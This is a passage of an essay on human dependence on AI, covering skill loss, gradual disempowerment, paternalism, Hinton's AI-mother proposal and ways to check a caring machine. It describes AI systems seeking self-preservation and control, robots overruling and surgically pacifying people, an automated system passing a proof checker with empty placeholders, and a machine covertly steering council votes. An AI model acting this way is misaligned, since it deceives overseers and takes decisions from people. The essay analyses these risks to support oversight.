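Something like this has happened without any AI. In the 2000s the US government needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish nuclear warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency responsible had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. Relearning the process took at least a year and cost millions of dollars. The new batches failed at first because modern cleaning removed an impurity that the material needed, and the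 original makers had not known it was necessary.

Jeannot expects research to follow the same path. A trained scientist may do good work and teach others for thirty years, but computing hardware is obsolete in three to five. An institution that has bought hardware therefore feels pressure to use it as heavily as possible. If a machine does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, hiring fewer students looks rational. Some universities are already admitting fewer doctoral students, though mostly for other reasons. Park reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026 and that Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half, after a year of turmoil in federal funding.

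A manual method can also become useless while people still know it. This would happen on a power grid if its newer factories depended on layouts that only a program can find.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the most developed account of where this could lead. They argue that people could lose control of their own institutions without any AI system seizing power. Governments have needed people to pay taxes, fight and staff offices, and companies have needed them to work and buy. That need gives people leverage, because a general strike stops a country and an unhappy workforce costs money. Votes and laws also matter, but Kulveit and colleagues think these have worked partly because of this need.

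If machines do most of the work, governments can raise most of their money from companies that employ almost nobody, and can enforce their decisions without needing many officials or soldiers to cooperate. Each replacement of people by machines may be reasonable by itself. The effects spread between institutions because companies that gain from AI can spend some of the proceeds on politics and the media, which then shape the rules for companies. People would find it harder to object as the reasoning behind decisions grew harder to follow. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent, and could even threaten people's survival if institutions stopped providing for them.

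Critics have objected that this requires machines to fail their users in a puzzling way, because people with AI systems that faithfully serve them can ask whether they are losing power and what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that helping each person or company separately doesn't solve a problem that comes from competition between them. A manager may get an honest warning that replacing the staff will weaken everyone's position, and replace them anyway because a rival will. In a later essay, Kulveit compared some proposed solutions to a shell game because they keep moving the hard part, often to future AI systems that are supposed to solve it.

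Pensioners don't work, yet they have a good deal of political influence through their votes and savings. So people can keep power without being economically useful, at least while they live among others who are. It is harder to say whether people's rights to vote and own property would hold if nearly everybody were in this position, because those rights are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them.

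Oil states are the closest thing to a test, because their governments can live off a resource instead of their citizens' work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found little sign that oil had caused the difference. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and still is one. So citizens' loss of leverage looks like a real danger but not an inevitable one, and the strength of a country's institutions beforehand probably matters a great deal. But oil states still need people for nearly everything except revenue, so the comparison may understate the danger.

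### Forster's Machine

E. M. Forster imagined the end of this process in his 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation by screen. They spend their days exchanging ideas, and one lecturer warns against any that come from direct experience. The engineers who understood the Machine left full instructions, and each of their successors has mastered a portion of them, but "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole".

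At first that only means that understanding is spread across many people, and the Machine runs well for generations. Then the music develops odd gasping noises and the bathwater starts to smell. People complain to the committee in charge of repairs, and when nothing improves, they get used to it. Eventually they learn that the apparatus that repairs the Machine is also broken. When the Machine stops, the people who depend on it die, and only exiles living on the surface survive.

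The people in Forster's story have no other source of air, so it shows the danger at its most extreme. The most realistic detail is the repair committee, which still takes complaints and reassures people long after it has lost the ability to repair anything. Nobody outside the committee can tell that it can't make repairs.

### What the remedies would cost

Park wants governments to keep a reserve of trained people, and compares mathematicians to military officers and nuclear engineers, whom a country can't produce on demand. To maintain 50 experts while losing 5 percent a year, the water company would need two or three recruits annually, or about 20 trainees at any time if training lasts eight years. A single company has little reason to pay for this while its rivals don't, so either the public would probably have to pay or a rule would have to require every company to do so. The trainees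 would also need real work, because half-hearted practice doesn't seem to preserve a skill.

Park's essay makes an argument but gives no data on how well reserves work. The Fogbank affair is decent evidence of what happens without one. The US Naval Academy is a modest success, having brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015 because of worries about attacks on GPS. Paying for a reserve over decades is harder. Park recalls that a 1984 national report persuaded Congress to spend more on mathematics, but the commitment faded within ten years.

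Park also proposes that AI systems should have to state the claims behind an important decision in a form that another program can check. The same scarce experts would first have to write those claims precisely. When one team used an automated system to translate the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture into Lean, the system filled gaps with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. Another team succeeded only by assuming the two deepest results that the argument needs. Park accepts that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or answer the wrong question. For example, a proof that the selling program of 2010 followed its rule exactly would have been correct, but it would not have prevented the market crash.

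Another approach is to make people show how well they understand a system before they approve it. Barrett and colleagues designed tests for decision-makers and tried the rest of their method on two cases, including an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write safety-critical code. Working out what the managers would need to understand led the researchers to change the system and the safety argument as well as the paperwork. This is encouraging, but the researchers filled all the roles themselves. The process would slow a real company down, and the company would be tempted to have an AI system write the answers.

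Storey suggests habits for software teams that take less effort, such as having developers explain to each other code that they didn't write, and warns against letting AI produce explanations that nobody on the team has worked through. The support for these habits comes mostly from experience, and nobody seems to have tested them in a trial with code written by AI agents.

The remaining option is to slow down, either by adopting machine answers only as fast as people can absorb them or by developing more capable machines more slowly. Delay harms people when the machine is right, such as patients who would have taken a drug two years earlier. A company or country that slows down alone may lose ground to others, so slowing development would require an agreement that the main competitors keep. Slowing down would give people time to train experts and to repair tools they are losing, such as the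 readable chains of thought that Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on less and less.

Financial markets offer some evidence about slowing adoption. A five-second pause was enough to stop the fall in 2010, and regulators later made exchanges halt trading in any share whose price moves too fast. On 24 August 2015 those rules set off nearly 1,300 halts, and many traders found it harder to tell what shares were worth. The 2010 pause helped by giving buyers time to return, but five seconds was too short for anyone to understand what the machines were doing.

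The cost of following them fully can be estimated. For people to read GitHub's new program as the agents wrote it, at 400 lines an hour, about seven engineers would have had to spend half of every working day reading. At $100 an hour, the 2,000 hours would have cost $200,000, more than the agents cost. GitHub could easily afford that for one important program. But a rule that people must read everything agents write would cancel much of the saving that makes companies use agents, so it would probably have to cover only systems whose failure would do serious harm.

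## Whether people cared for by machines would live like children

Suppose the machines running the water and power never fail, nobody can turn them against anyone, and they reliably care how people's lives go. People still can't follow the machines' reasoning and no longer produce what they live on. Many would complain that such people live like children, but plenty of children are happy, so the complaint needs explaining.

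### What makes someone a child

A six-year-old understands little of what happens to her and doesn't provide for herself. Adults overrule her for her own good and expect her to grow up.

Many adults share a child's lack of understanding or reliance on others without living like children. A patient may have no idea how a cancer drug works, and a pensioner lives on what other people produce. Being overruled is different. Schapiro's *Childhood and Personhood* describes a father who lets his two-year-old daughter pick her pyjamas. If she insists on a thin pair on a cold night and he can't persuade her to change her mind, he makes her wear something warmer. If he did this to his wife, she would object that he was treating her like a child. Even when he doesn't step in, his daughter has a choice only because he allows it.

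The philosopher Schapiro argues that adults have this authority because a child can't yet make choices that are fully her own. A toddler has strong wishes but no settled point of view from which to accept some impulses and reject others, so an adult who blocks a wish isn't straightforwardly overruling the child herself. Schapiro compares this to severe depression. If a depressed friend sets out to quit a job they normally enjoy, others may be entitled to interfere, but only because the illness is controlling the friend's choices. The usual justification, that children choose badly, isn't enough, since many adults also choose badly and may still refuse life-saving treatment or turn down reading lessons.

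Schapiro (1999), in *What is a child?*, says that treating someone like a child is wrong on the face of it unless the person is one. On this account, a superintelligence would have no right to overrule adults just because it chose better than they did, since their choices would still be their own.

The distinction may be harder to maintain in practice. In England, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that someone is unable to decide, which fits Schapiro's view. But the Act also requires the person to understand the relevant information, including the foreseeable consequences. If a machine foresaw consequences that nobody could understand, someone reading the Act strictly might conclude that nobody was competent to decide. People could avoid this by agreeing in advance that a rough understanding is enough, which English courts already accept.

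Unlike children, people cared for by machines would not expect to grow up. Many people share what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Childhood* calls a broadly Aristotelian view, in which a child is an immature human being with the potential to mature. Schapiro holds that adults may govern children only if they help them become able to govern themselves, and kind rule that infantilises them does not meet this condition. Gheaus writes that if Kantians are right about the value of self-government, adults have a duty to free children from childhood. Unless people could enlarge their minds, they would never become as capable as their machines, so care that lasted until they did would never end.

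### Older warnings

Immanuel Kant thought adults could stay immature by choice. In his essay *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), he defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance, and blamed most of it on laziness and cowardice. He wrote that people find it comfortable to have a book that understands for them, a pastor who acts as their conscience and a doctor who decides their diet. Their guardians then warn them that walking alone is dangerous, although people would learn to do it after a few falls. In 1793 Kant added that a government that treated its subjects as a father treats his children would be the greatest despotism imaginable, however benevolent it was.

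Kant was complaining about people who could understand things for themselves if they tried. Someone who relies on a proof that would take eight years to read isn't being lazy. His complaint applies better to people who let a machine decide matters they could think through themselves, such as whether to forgive a brother.

Alexis de Tocqueville feared something similar from democratic government. In the second part of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined a vast, mild power that would look after citizens' pleasures, manage their main affairs and spare them the trouble of thinking. Unlike parents, who prepare children for adulthood, it would try to keep people in childhood permanently. It would rarely force anyone to act, but would regulate daily life with small, complicated rules until people stopped attempting much. Tocqueville didn't think elections would cure this, because citizens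 would stop being dependent only long enough to choose their masters.

In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots care for people under orders "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They follow these orders so thoroughly that they forbid driving and sharp tools. A little girl gives up the violin because she will never play as well as they do. When their inventor tries to stop them, they operate on his brain, and he wakes up content and believing that he imagined it all. The robots are reliable and mean well, but they count unhappiness as a harm and treat it with surgery.

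In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the loss of human ability and independence "enfeeblement". He estimated that people have spent about a trillion person-years passing on what they know, and pointed out that they will have less reason to continue once machines can run civilisation. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) quotes Russell's image of people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse thinks losing knowledge is a lesser problem than the possibility that people might also lose the capacity to care about anything.

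Rousse describes caring as a set of skills that people need to practise. These skills are letting unexpected things matter, putting a vague concern into words, committing without guarantees, and making and keeping promises to each other. A machine that always offers the best option and writes every difficult letter removes the occasions for practice. This plausibly explains how a safe life could become empty, but Rousse doesn't measure whether help has this effect, and many pensioners care about a great deal even though they are provided for.

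### An AI mother

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, accepts the comparison between people cared for by machines and children. In August 2025 he suggested that companies give AI something like "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports his argument that any intelligent agent will soon try to stay alive and gain more control, because both help it achieve almost anything else, and that people won't be able to dominate machines much cleverer than themselves. The only example Hinton knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so he wants to copy that relationship.

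In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton describes how babies get their mothers to look after them. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, and her hormones reward her for looking after the baby. These responses took a great deal of evolution to develop.

Hinton's example of a mother and baby shows less control than he needs. A baby can get its mother to feed it by crying, but it has no say in where the family lives or whether it gets vaccinated, and a two-year-old who doesn't want to go to bed usually has to go anyway. This limited control may be enough to keep people alive, which is Hinton's main concern, but it wouldn't let them run their own lives.

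*AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) calls the metaphor sexist because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. That is a good reason to rename the disposition Hinton describes, but a machine could have it under any name. Boran also reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that a mother's care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate caring, with no guarantee that it would continue when its incentives changed. Cognitive scientists took up a related dispute in 2026, over whether AI is a new kind of being or a tool for prediction, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026).

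Other AI researchers disagreed about who should be in charge. According to illuminem, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that AI should be built to submit to humans as well as to have empathy. Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision, told Zhao (2025) that AI is a tool and that people must stay in control of it. Hinton thinks submission won't last once the machines are much cleverer than people. If he is right, Li has not shown how people could stay in control.

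Hinton has kept returning to the idea of AI as a mother. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that one of his slides at a 2026 conference in Toronto said an AI mother should want people to be happy and "to realize their full but rather limited potential". That wording at least leaves room for people to grow up somewhat. He also argued that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones, and called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

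He has seemed less certain whether the care would last. In an interview with Zhao (2025), he said an AI that could rewrite its own code would keep its maternal instincts, just as most mothers wouldn't switch theirs off. But EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), relying on a news agency's account of an October talk, says he questioned whether developers could make the protective drive survive such changes.

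Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tested part of the idea in a tiny simulated world. When people there get thirsty, a small neural network has two steps to bring them water, but it gets more reward for doing its own task. A second network, the "mother", first teaches it which actions are acceptable and is then removed. From then on, a veto blocks any action that scores below one half for anyone affected, provided a better one is available.

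The score takes later consequences into account. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Handing it over would poison someone. Carrying on with the task does no immediate harm but leaves no time to help safely, so it scores only 0.2. Replacing the water scores 1 and is the only action the veto allows. The networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, including ones where ignoring people had become more rewarding. But Balogh prevented the network's learning from changing the veto, and has no general result on whether a network that could remove the veto would keep it.

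Balogh's world also has no way to represent treating someone as an adult. Each outcome counts as relief, poisoning, a missed request or no harm, and nobody in it would rather fetch their own water. A machine could look after people perfectly by this measure while leaving them nothing to decide.

### A kind master

Boran reports that Hinton told interviewers people need AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". The political philosopher Philip Pettit would see being unable to fire the machine as the main problem. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that being free means nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you. A slave with a kind master therefore isn't free, even if the master never interferes. The slave can do as they like only as long as the master's mood lasts, and so has reason to watch that mood and stay on the master's good side.

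If a machine's kindness couldn't change, people would have no need to watch its moods or flatter it as a slave flatters a master, but the machine would still decide what counted as kind. The robots in Williamson's story never waver, which only makes things worse for the inventor.

Pettit accepts some interference. In a later book, *On the People's Terms* (2012), he imagines giving a friend the key to his drinks cupboard with instructions to return it only at a day's notice. If Pettit begs for the key that evening and the friend refuses, the friend isn't dominating him, because Pettit set the terms and can change them tomorrow. By the same reasoning, a machine could refuse people things without dominating them, provided it followed rules they had made and could still change.

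John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that judgment, like muscle, grows only with use, so people who don't make their own choices don't develop it. He granted that someone who lets others plan their life might be guided onto a good path and kept from harm, but asked what they would be worth as a human being. He also imagined machines in human form that built houses, fought battles and said prayers, and thought that replacing even the imperfect men and women of his day with them would be a considerable loss.

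Mill also argued that people usually know their own circumstances best. That argument would fail if a superintelligence had enough information to know them better. His claim that someone's own way of living is best *because* it is their own would still hold, since a life that a machine chooses for someone is not one they chose themselves, however intelligent the machine is.

Mill wrote that an official may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the official should warn them and let them decide. The exception for unsafe bridges could easily grow, since a machine that could foresee unhappy marriages and failed businesses might detect similar dangers everywhere. But it would nearly always have time to give a warning, and Mill's rule would then require it to let people decide for themselves.

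Mill made a worse exception for whole peoples, arguing that despotism was legitimate for societies he considered still in their childhood, provided that it improved them. He spent most of his career working for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. A superintelligence could use the same argument against everyone. Under Schapiro's account, this argument fails because the right to decide doesn't depend on deciding well.

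### Worlds where stronger minds decide

Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in two essays what would be left for people to do in a world with benevolent superintelligences. *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) discusses the Culture, the rich and peaceful society in Iain M. Banks's novels, where vast artificial Minds run everything and people do as they please. Yudkowsky noticed that the Minds make the decisions that matter, so the humans are hardly the main characters in their own civilisation. In *The Player of Games* (1988), for example, a human champion travels to a cruel empire to play the game on which its politics depends, while the Minds use his matches to bring the empire down. Yudkowsky would prefer that people, at least to begin with, build powerful systems that aren't persons and not create such minds at all.

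Building machines with no inner life would spare people from having other minds as rivals. But it isn't clear that this would leave people any more to decide, since they still wouldn't be planning the economy if such a machine planned it for them.

*Free to Optimize* (2009) comes closer to a solution. Yudkowsky starts from the legal principle that courts should follow precedent so that the law is predictable and people can plan. A superintelligence might likewise improve the background rules of the world and let people steer their own lives within them, even where it could have picked a better outcome. Someone who plants an orchard could then count on the result depending on the soil and their own work.

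A powerful guardian that holds back is still making a choice. A rule of non-interference is easiest to defend when the person who takes the risk is also the one who suffers, but driving also endangers others. Road crashes kill roughly 1.2 million people a year. If people insisted on driving themselves and the machine let them, some of those killed would be children in the back seat who had never agreed to the risk.

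The philosopher Vallor (2024) would object to describing people as outclassed. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she argues that calling AI "superhuman" devalues human agency and hides what people care about in being human. At a 2023 conference, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster.

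Vallor's essay is partly out of date, because machines that settle famous mathematical problems are doing more than working quickly, and a word for them is useful. But she is right that being better at tasks doesn't make something better than a person or entitle it to rule. If she is also right that machines feel nothing, people under their care would have capable guardians that didn't love them.

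### Dependence as a normal condition

The complaint about living like children can also exaggerate how independent adults are. The philosopher Eva Kittay wrote *Love's Labor* (1999) partly from the experience of raising her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities and will always need others to look after her. Sesha loves music and the people around her, and needing care does not lessen her dignity or anyone else's. Kittay argues that political philosophers have pictured society as an agreement among independent adults, even though everyone starts life dependent on others and most people become dependent again.

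Alasdair MacIntyre argues in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that people should acknowledge dependence as part of a good life. People learn to reason for themselves only because others looked after them first, and they later look after others. The people who help them may not be the ones they helped, but over a lifetime most people both give and receive help.

These are good reasons not to be ashamed of needing help, but they don't support every kind of care. Kittay wants carers to pay close attention to what the person they care for wants. MacIntyre wants people to become independent reasoners as far as they can. If the machines needed nothing, people would also have no way to return their care. People could still look after each other, unless they had handed that over to machines too. A grandmother's storytelling may matter more to a child than a machine's, even if the machine is better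 at it.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) discusses what people would do if machines could do everything better. Losing paid work would be a smaller change than losing the reasons for many other activities. Exercise would lose much of its point if a pill kept everyone fit, and so would learning a language if translation were perfect. Bostrom answers that life could still contain pleasure, rich experience and activities that people enjoy for their own sake. People could also take on goals that they can reach only by their own efforts, such as keeping a promise to knit a friend a scarf.

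Chess is the usual evidence that people keep enjoying an activity after machines surpass them at it. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for many years, yet Chess.com passed 200 million registered members in 2025. Most players want a good game against somebody near their own level, and the existence of stronger programs doesn't spoil that. But it does discourage some players. Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player, there was an entity he couldn't defeat.

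Chess also has a rule against outside help, which organisers enforce, so during a game players make every decision themselves and bear the consequences. Chess is therefore good evidence that an activity can stay worthwhile when machines do it better, but it gives little reason to think people would be content if machines also decided where they lived and how they brought up their children.

Evidence from people who no longer have to work is mixed. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues found in 2020 that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes remained more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time but borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had dropped its fee. They were also poor and had lost their jobs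 against their will, whereas the lottery winners could choose whether to keep working. People seem to cope well with not having to provide for themselves when they still control the rest of their lives.

### Terms for a guardian

If dependence is childlike because someone else is in authority, people could try to accept the care and keep the authority. Machines could, for example, help only on request. Schapiro points out that an action is paternalistic when it imposes a benefit instead of offering it. A machine could tell a man that his chest pain looks like a heart attack and offer to call an ambulance, and he could refuse. If he collapsed before he could answer, the machine would have to follow his earlier instructions or act on its best guess.

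Help on request doesn't prevent enfeeblement, because people may ask for too much. Rousse describes the writer Brian Christian's view that powerful AI could become a carer who spoils people, and that good carers sometimes act against what someone wants now for that person's own good. This can mean overruling someone, as when a parent takes away a child's pen, but it can also mean only refusing to help. A tutor who won't write a pupil's essay leaves the pupil free to write it or find another tutor. But if one machine were the only source of medicine, its refusals would have the same effect as orders. A person could also ask in advance to be refused, as Pettit's drinker does.

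If a machine refused something, it could owe people an explanation. Schapiro says that adults must present a restriction to children as a principle, not as one person's will, even when the children can't yet grasp the principle. Adults are entitled to more. She notes that doctors owe adult patients the truth, even when the patients are inexperienced. A machine that refused to help a town dig a tunnel should say what it expected to go wrong, how sure it was and what would change its answer, even if nobody could understand the geology.

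People could also reserve some matters for human decision, such as going to war, changing the constitution, punishing criminals and raising children. They would have to accept that some of these decisions would turn out worse than if machines had made them. Almost everyone would want an exception for catastrophes, but a machine that decided for itself what counted as a catastrophe could use the exception to take over any of the reserved decisions.

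Who writes the list matters more. If the machine does, people are like the girl with her pyjamas, who may choose within limits her father sets. An adult arrangement would let people add to the list or remove things from it, even when the machine thought them foolish to do so.

Finally, people could have a way to leave the machines' care. A community can turn down much of the technology around it, as the Old Order Amish do when they refuse mains electricity and many other technologies that their neighbours use. Leaving would be harder for people who had lost the skills to grow food or treat disease, and they would also need land and tools. Parents who left would be deciding for their children too. An adult may refuse treatment for their own cancer, but few people think a parent may refuse it for a child whom the machine could easily cure.

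### Whether people could tell

A kind machine wouldn't necessarily keep to these terms. It might conclude that people are happiest when they believe they are in charge. The father could avoid a quarrel by hiding the thin pyjamas before his daughter opened the drawer, and she would think she had chosen freely.

People could check some of the machine's promises about what it does without understanding its reasons. If they kept their own records, they could see whether it acted without being asked. They could also make it publish its rules for refusing help, then compare its later refusals with those rules. If it claimed to refuse only when other people were in danger, a volunteer could test this, without knowing how it estimates danger, by asking for help with something that endangered nobody else, such as a solo climb. A refusal would show that the rule was false or that the machine had broken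 it.

Influence would be harder to detect. Suppose a machine advises town councils on questions where they would otherwise split evenly, and it words its advice so that the option it prefers wins 55 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing, using the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms, people would need about this many decisions:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 780

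A large country's councils might make that many similar decisions in a year. Researchers could learn how councils decide without the machine by picking some at random to go without its advice, though this would require even more decisions. But a country might decide only once whether to let machines run its courts, and no statistical test could show whether the machine had steered that vote. A clever machine could also leave the councils' decisions alone and steer only the vote on the courts.

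People could ask other machines to look for manipulation, and a debate between rival machines might expose some of it. Neither would help if similar training had led the other machines to agree with the first that steering people a little was kind.

Refusals based on danger would be the hardest to check. If the machine said that the tunnel would flood and kill the workers, people could drill a test hole or ask for a second opinion, but they couldn't safely find out by digging the tunnel. They would have to decide whether to trust the machine's record on smaller projects. An arrangement that treated people as adults would let volunteers dig anyway, as long as a flood wouldn't kill anyone else.

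It would be easier to test whether the machine let people leave. A few thousand volunteers could live without it for a year, with land and tools set aside for them. The experiment would have to start while some people still had basic practical skills, such as running a water pump. The volunteers would find out whether the machine tried to draw them back, and which of the things it had done for them they could still do themselves.
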